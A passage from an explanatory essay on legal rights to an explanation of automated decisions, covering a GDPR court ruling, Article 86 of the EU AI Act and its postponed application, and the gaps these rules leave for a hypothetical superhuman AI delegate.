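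The judges held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in her position a genuine right to an explanation. The firm had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data in a form she could understand, however complex the system was. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not follow either. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm thought an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

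The court did not require complete reasons, and even treated excessive detail as a failure to explain. But a plausible justification that played no part in the decision would not satisfy the words "actually applied". The UK judges wanted something similar from the council in the Dover case. A superhuman delegate's owner would also have to deal with the limits of what the customer can understand, because it could not plead that the reasoning was too difficult for them.

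Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates another right, which also covers decisions people make using an AI system's output. It applies to listed "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, credit and the courts. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

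Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Although the regulation set no new date for Article 86, the right depends on that classification and will probably have little practical effect before then. Systems already in use by 2 December 2027 are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

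| Who owes the explanation | What it must cover |
|---|---|
| An English judge | How the judge resolved the issues vital to the decision |
| A British doctor recommending treatment | Material risks and reasonable alternatives |
| An organisation that makes a significant decision about someone by automated means alone (GDPR) | The procedure and principles actually applied to that person's data |
| An organisation that uses a listed high-risk system (Article 86) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

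None of these rules requires a complete account. But the law sometimes requires an explanation for a machine's decision when it wouldn't for a person's. If a shop assistant had refused the Austrian customer on a hunch, neither European rule would have entitled the customer to know why.

The rules still leave gaps that would matter for a superhuman delegate. A system that diagnosed infections in babies would usually count as a medical device, which the AI Act regulates separately, so the parents could not normally rely on Article 86. They might have a right to an explanation under the GDPR if the system decided alone, but probably not if a doctor had genuinely made the final decision. The residents of the valley would probably have no claim under the GDPR, because a decision about where to build houses is not about their personal data.
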